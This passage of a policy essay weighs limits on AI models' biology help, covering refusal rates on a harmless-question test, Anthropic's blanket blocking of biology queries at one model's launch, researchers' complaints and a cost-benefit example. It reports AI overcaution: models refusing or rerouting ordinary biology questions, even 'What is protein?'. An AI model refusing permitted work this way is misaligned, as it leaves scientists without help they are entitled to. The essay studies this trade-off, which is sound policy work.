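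There was also no sign of a danger specific to PCR. PCR makes pieces of DNA in a tube, while recombinant DNA work can produce living microbes that could escape. Anyone who wants to use PCR to copy a gene from a dangerous microbe must already have some of its DNA. The National Research Council describes "much soul-searching" among scientists over recombinant DNA, but mentions nothing similar for PCR.

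A limit on PCR would therefore not have been worth having in 1986 even if it had worked perfectly, because there was hardly any danger for it to reduce. That makes PCR a poor test of step 4, which concerns limits that would be worth having if they worked.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

The clearest drawback of limiting AI models is that they refuse legitimate questions. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures this with 144 harmless biology questions. The table combines results from Marshall and colleagues, SecureBio's later runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the developers' own run of the test on their model.

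| Model | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.7, November 2026 | About 80% | 97–99% |
| Beam | 63–67% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

A model can refuse most risky questions and few harmless ones, as Grok 4.7 does. The number of harmless questions refused seems to rise steeply when a developer tries to block nearly all the risky ones.

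Most biologists would probably see a lower rate of mistaken refusals than these percentages. Ten of the test's 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made their mistaken refusals mostly on those themes. A virologist might run into the filter every day and a plant geneticist only rarely.

Anthropic was even stricter when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

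In August Anthropic retrained the filter that switches questions from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5, which cut the number of switches by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still passed on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic did not yet consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. A switch hinders the user less than a refusal, because Opus 5 still answers. But some users also had sessions stop in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

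More precise filters are hard to build because good and bad research can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about extracting toxins would also have blocked that work.

### What researchers complain about

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research how a soap-like substance helps remove human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to find the microbes causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded the answers. Two of the open-weight models scored highest, both at 85%, and one of their answers cost five cents. Opus 5 scored 75%.

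This was one question with one judge, but it is awkward for both sides of the debate. The refusal barely hindered the researchers, because they could get a good answer elsewhere for five cents. For the same reason, it would have done little to protect the public if the question had been dangerous. Refusals hinder researchers most, and protect the public most, when no other available model can do the work.

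*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist on the blog Cremieux, makes a broader complaint. The biologist argues that all technology can be misused, so anyone who wants to limit this one should have to prove that it is unusually dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the contents of its biosecurity tests, which makes its evidence hard to check. The biologist also found mistakes in a biology test that Anthropic did release, including a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mice.

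Keeping the tests secret is a weakness, but publishing them could spread dangerous information. Letting outside specialists examine them in confidence would help. The demand for proof is harder to satisfy because the most convincing proof would be an attack.

The biologist also accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of choosing examples of regulation that have survived, such as the rules for aircraft, and forgetting those that governments abandoned, such as the old export controls on cryptography. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to choosing PCR, a famous success, as the precedent.

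Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much research these refusals prevent. Marshall and colleagues list the real-world downsides as a question for future work. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis argue that treating AI as a technology with good and bad uses leads governments to concentrate on the risks and neglect the benefits. They want governments to pursue the benefits directly, for example by funding AI research on new antibiotics and very rare diseases, which companies have too little reason to pay for.

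### How large the danger might be

The danger is even harder to measure than the cost. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

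These numbers are opinions, because there are hardly any past cases to count, and new evidence can change them. Most forecasters in a later survey slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 give some idea of what limits achieve in practice. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the company concluded that people linked to hostile states "routinely evade our access controls", though it did not take the cases as a sign that Claude was about to enable an attack. The company still found and stopped these users after the controls failed to keep them out, but it can't know how many others it missed.

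### David Bray's case for detection

David Bray would rather put effort into detecting outbreaks than into limiting AI. Bray was head of information technology for the US bioterrorism preparedness programme during the 2001 anthrax attacks. *Biological Smoke Detectors* argues that limits on AI restrain only people who follow the rules. Others can use criminal models such as WormGPT or train their own on public data, and nobody can monitor them when they do.

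Bray points out that cities responded to fires by installing smoke detectors and making buildings harder to burn, not by banning matches. The biological equivalent would be routine testing of wastewater and of the air in transport hubs, which could reveal a new pathogen days or weeks before hospitals see patients. These tests wouldn't need to identify anyone.

The proposal's greatest strength is that it works whatever the source of an outbreak. Animal viruses will keep spreading to humans even if nobody misuses AI, so the money would not be wasted. Detection also avoids the hardest problem with limits on AI, which is telling an attacker's question from a vaccine researcher's. It takes nothing away from researchers, and it stays useful when open-weight models catch up.

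But detection can only begin after a release, when people may already be infected. A smoke detector saves lives because people can leave and firefighters can arrive in minutes. In 2020 laboratories had a PCR test within days, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccine backed by large trials until about 11 months later. Bray accepts that this is too slow and wants to shorten the time between detecting a pathogen and having a remedy.

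Bray's worry about driving misuse out of sight is reasonable, but it applies mainly to limits strict enough to make suspicious users leave. Until then, a company can monitor their accounts, as Anthropic did in its five cases. This monitoring can detect misuse months before there is anything to find in wastewater.

### Combining detection and restriction

Governments can require safeguards on advanced models and also monitor for disease nationwide. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) recommend both in *Deterrence by Resilience*, because they don't think prevention alone can remove the risk. Bray suggests that communities could start monitoring without government action, much as families buy smoke alarms. *Deterrence by Resilience* calls for legal requirements for the system's coverage and speed, and a dedicated fund to pay for them. The Belfer Center describes current US outbreak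 detection as "too reactive".

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 RAND report that also combines restriction with detection. The report's nine measures include limiting access to sensitive information, disrupting the supply of materials and looking for signs of misuse. It also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack is less attractive if a country can contain it quickly. Restricting public data could slow science, so the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes letting legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets.

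Good early detection makes a limit on AI less valuable, but the limit still saves lives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit stops 20% of attacks and early detection prevents half the deaths from the rest. Together they leave 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of expected deaths, so they prevent 60%. Detection alone would prevent 50%, so the limit adds 10 percentage points, compared with the 20 it would add if there were no detection.

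### Accidents by well-meaning users

Wider access to biology could also cause harm that no one intends. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI will probably lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, which may raise the total number of accidents. It points especially to the risk from hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials without proper safety systems.

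The total number of accidents can rise even if each person becomes more careful. For example, if AI doubled the number of people doing risky experiments and cut each person's chance of an accident by 30%, there would be 40% more accidents (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). These numbers are also invented.

PCR offers little guidance on limiting biology help from AI models. A beginner's mistake with PCR usually gives a wrong result or no result, whereas an AI model can help with far more of biology, including work where a mistake could infect someone.

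This is a reason for some limits, but not for refusing as much as possible. Biosafety is one of the subjects close to the boundary in the BioTIER test, so an overcautious model might refuse to tell a beginner how to work safely. GovAI proposes requiring safety certification for access to the riskiest AI abilities. That would let trained people use them and give others a reason to get training. It would also help prevent accidents, which checking users' intentions cannot do. GovAI still wants separate measures against deliberate attacks, because they are usually more serious than accidents, though less common.

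### A break-even example

A rough calculation can show when an imperfect limit is worth having. Every input here is invented:

- Refusals cost $500 million a year in lost benefits.
- Without the limit, the model would add 1% to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $1 trillion.
- The limit stops 30% of attempts.
- An open copy of the model appears after four months, and from then on the limit stops nobody.

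The expected value of the protection in the first year is:

1% × 30% × $1 trillion × 4/12 = $1 billion

The limit's benefit is therefore twice its cost, even though it misses 70% of attempts and works for only a third of the year. Its benefit would equal its cost if the added chance of an attack were 0.5%.

The next table changes one input at a time. The last column shows the value of the protection divided by the cost, so the limit is worth having when this ratio is above 1.

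| Input | Starting value | Range | Protection divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of an attack | 1% | 0.01% to 2% | 0.02 to 4 |
| Yearly benefit lost | $500 million | $2 billion to $100 million | 0.5 to 10 |
| Share of attempts stopped | 30% | 10% to 60% | 0.67 to 4 |
| Months before an open copy | 4 | 3 to 7 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

The chance of an attack changes the answer most, by a factor of 200, because its range is the widest and not because the formula gives it special weight. The wide range seems justified, since researchers can measure how far open models lag but have no record of attacks from which to estimate a yearly chance. The size of the catastrophe affects the answer in the same way. If an attack would kill 10 million people instead of 100,000, the protection would be worth 200 times its cost.

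The number of months before an open copy appears matters least, although opponents of limits often treat a short delay as a decisive argument against them. In this example, the limit does more good than harm if the delay lasts more than two months.

The example also understates the case for the limit, because it assumes that researchers lose benefits for the whole year. If they too switch to the open copy after four months, the cost falls to about $167 million and the protection is worth six times as much. The cost and the protection then end together, so the length of the delay affects how much there is to gain but not whether the limit is worth having. A set-up cost would make short delays less worthwhile, while using the time to build defences would make them more worthwhile.

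Developers can do more about the cost of refusals than about the chance that somebody plans an attack. If an improvement like Anthropic's August update cut the $500 million cost by 85% without reducing protection, the limit would be worth about 13 times its cost.

The lost benefits can include lives as well as money. At $10 million per death, $500 million a year is equivalent to 50 deaths, perhaps among patients whose treatment arrived too late. The limit would prevent an average of 100 deaths a year, but in most years there would be no attack to prevent, and the patients would still be treated too late.
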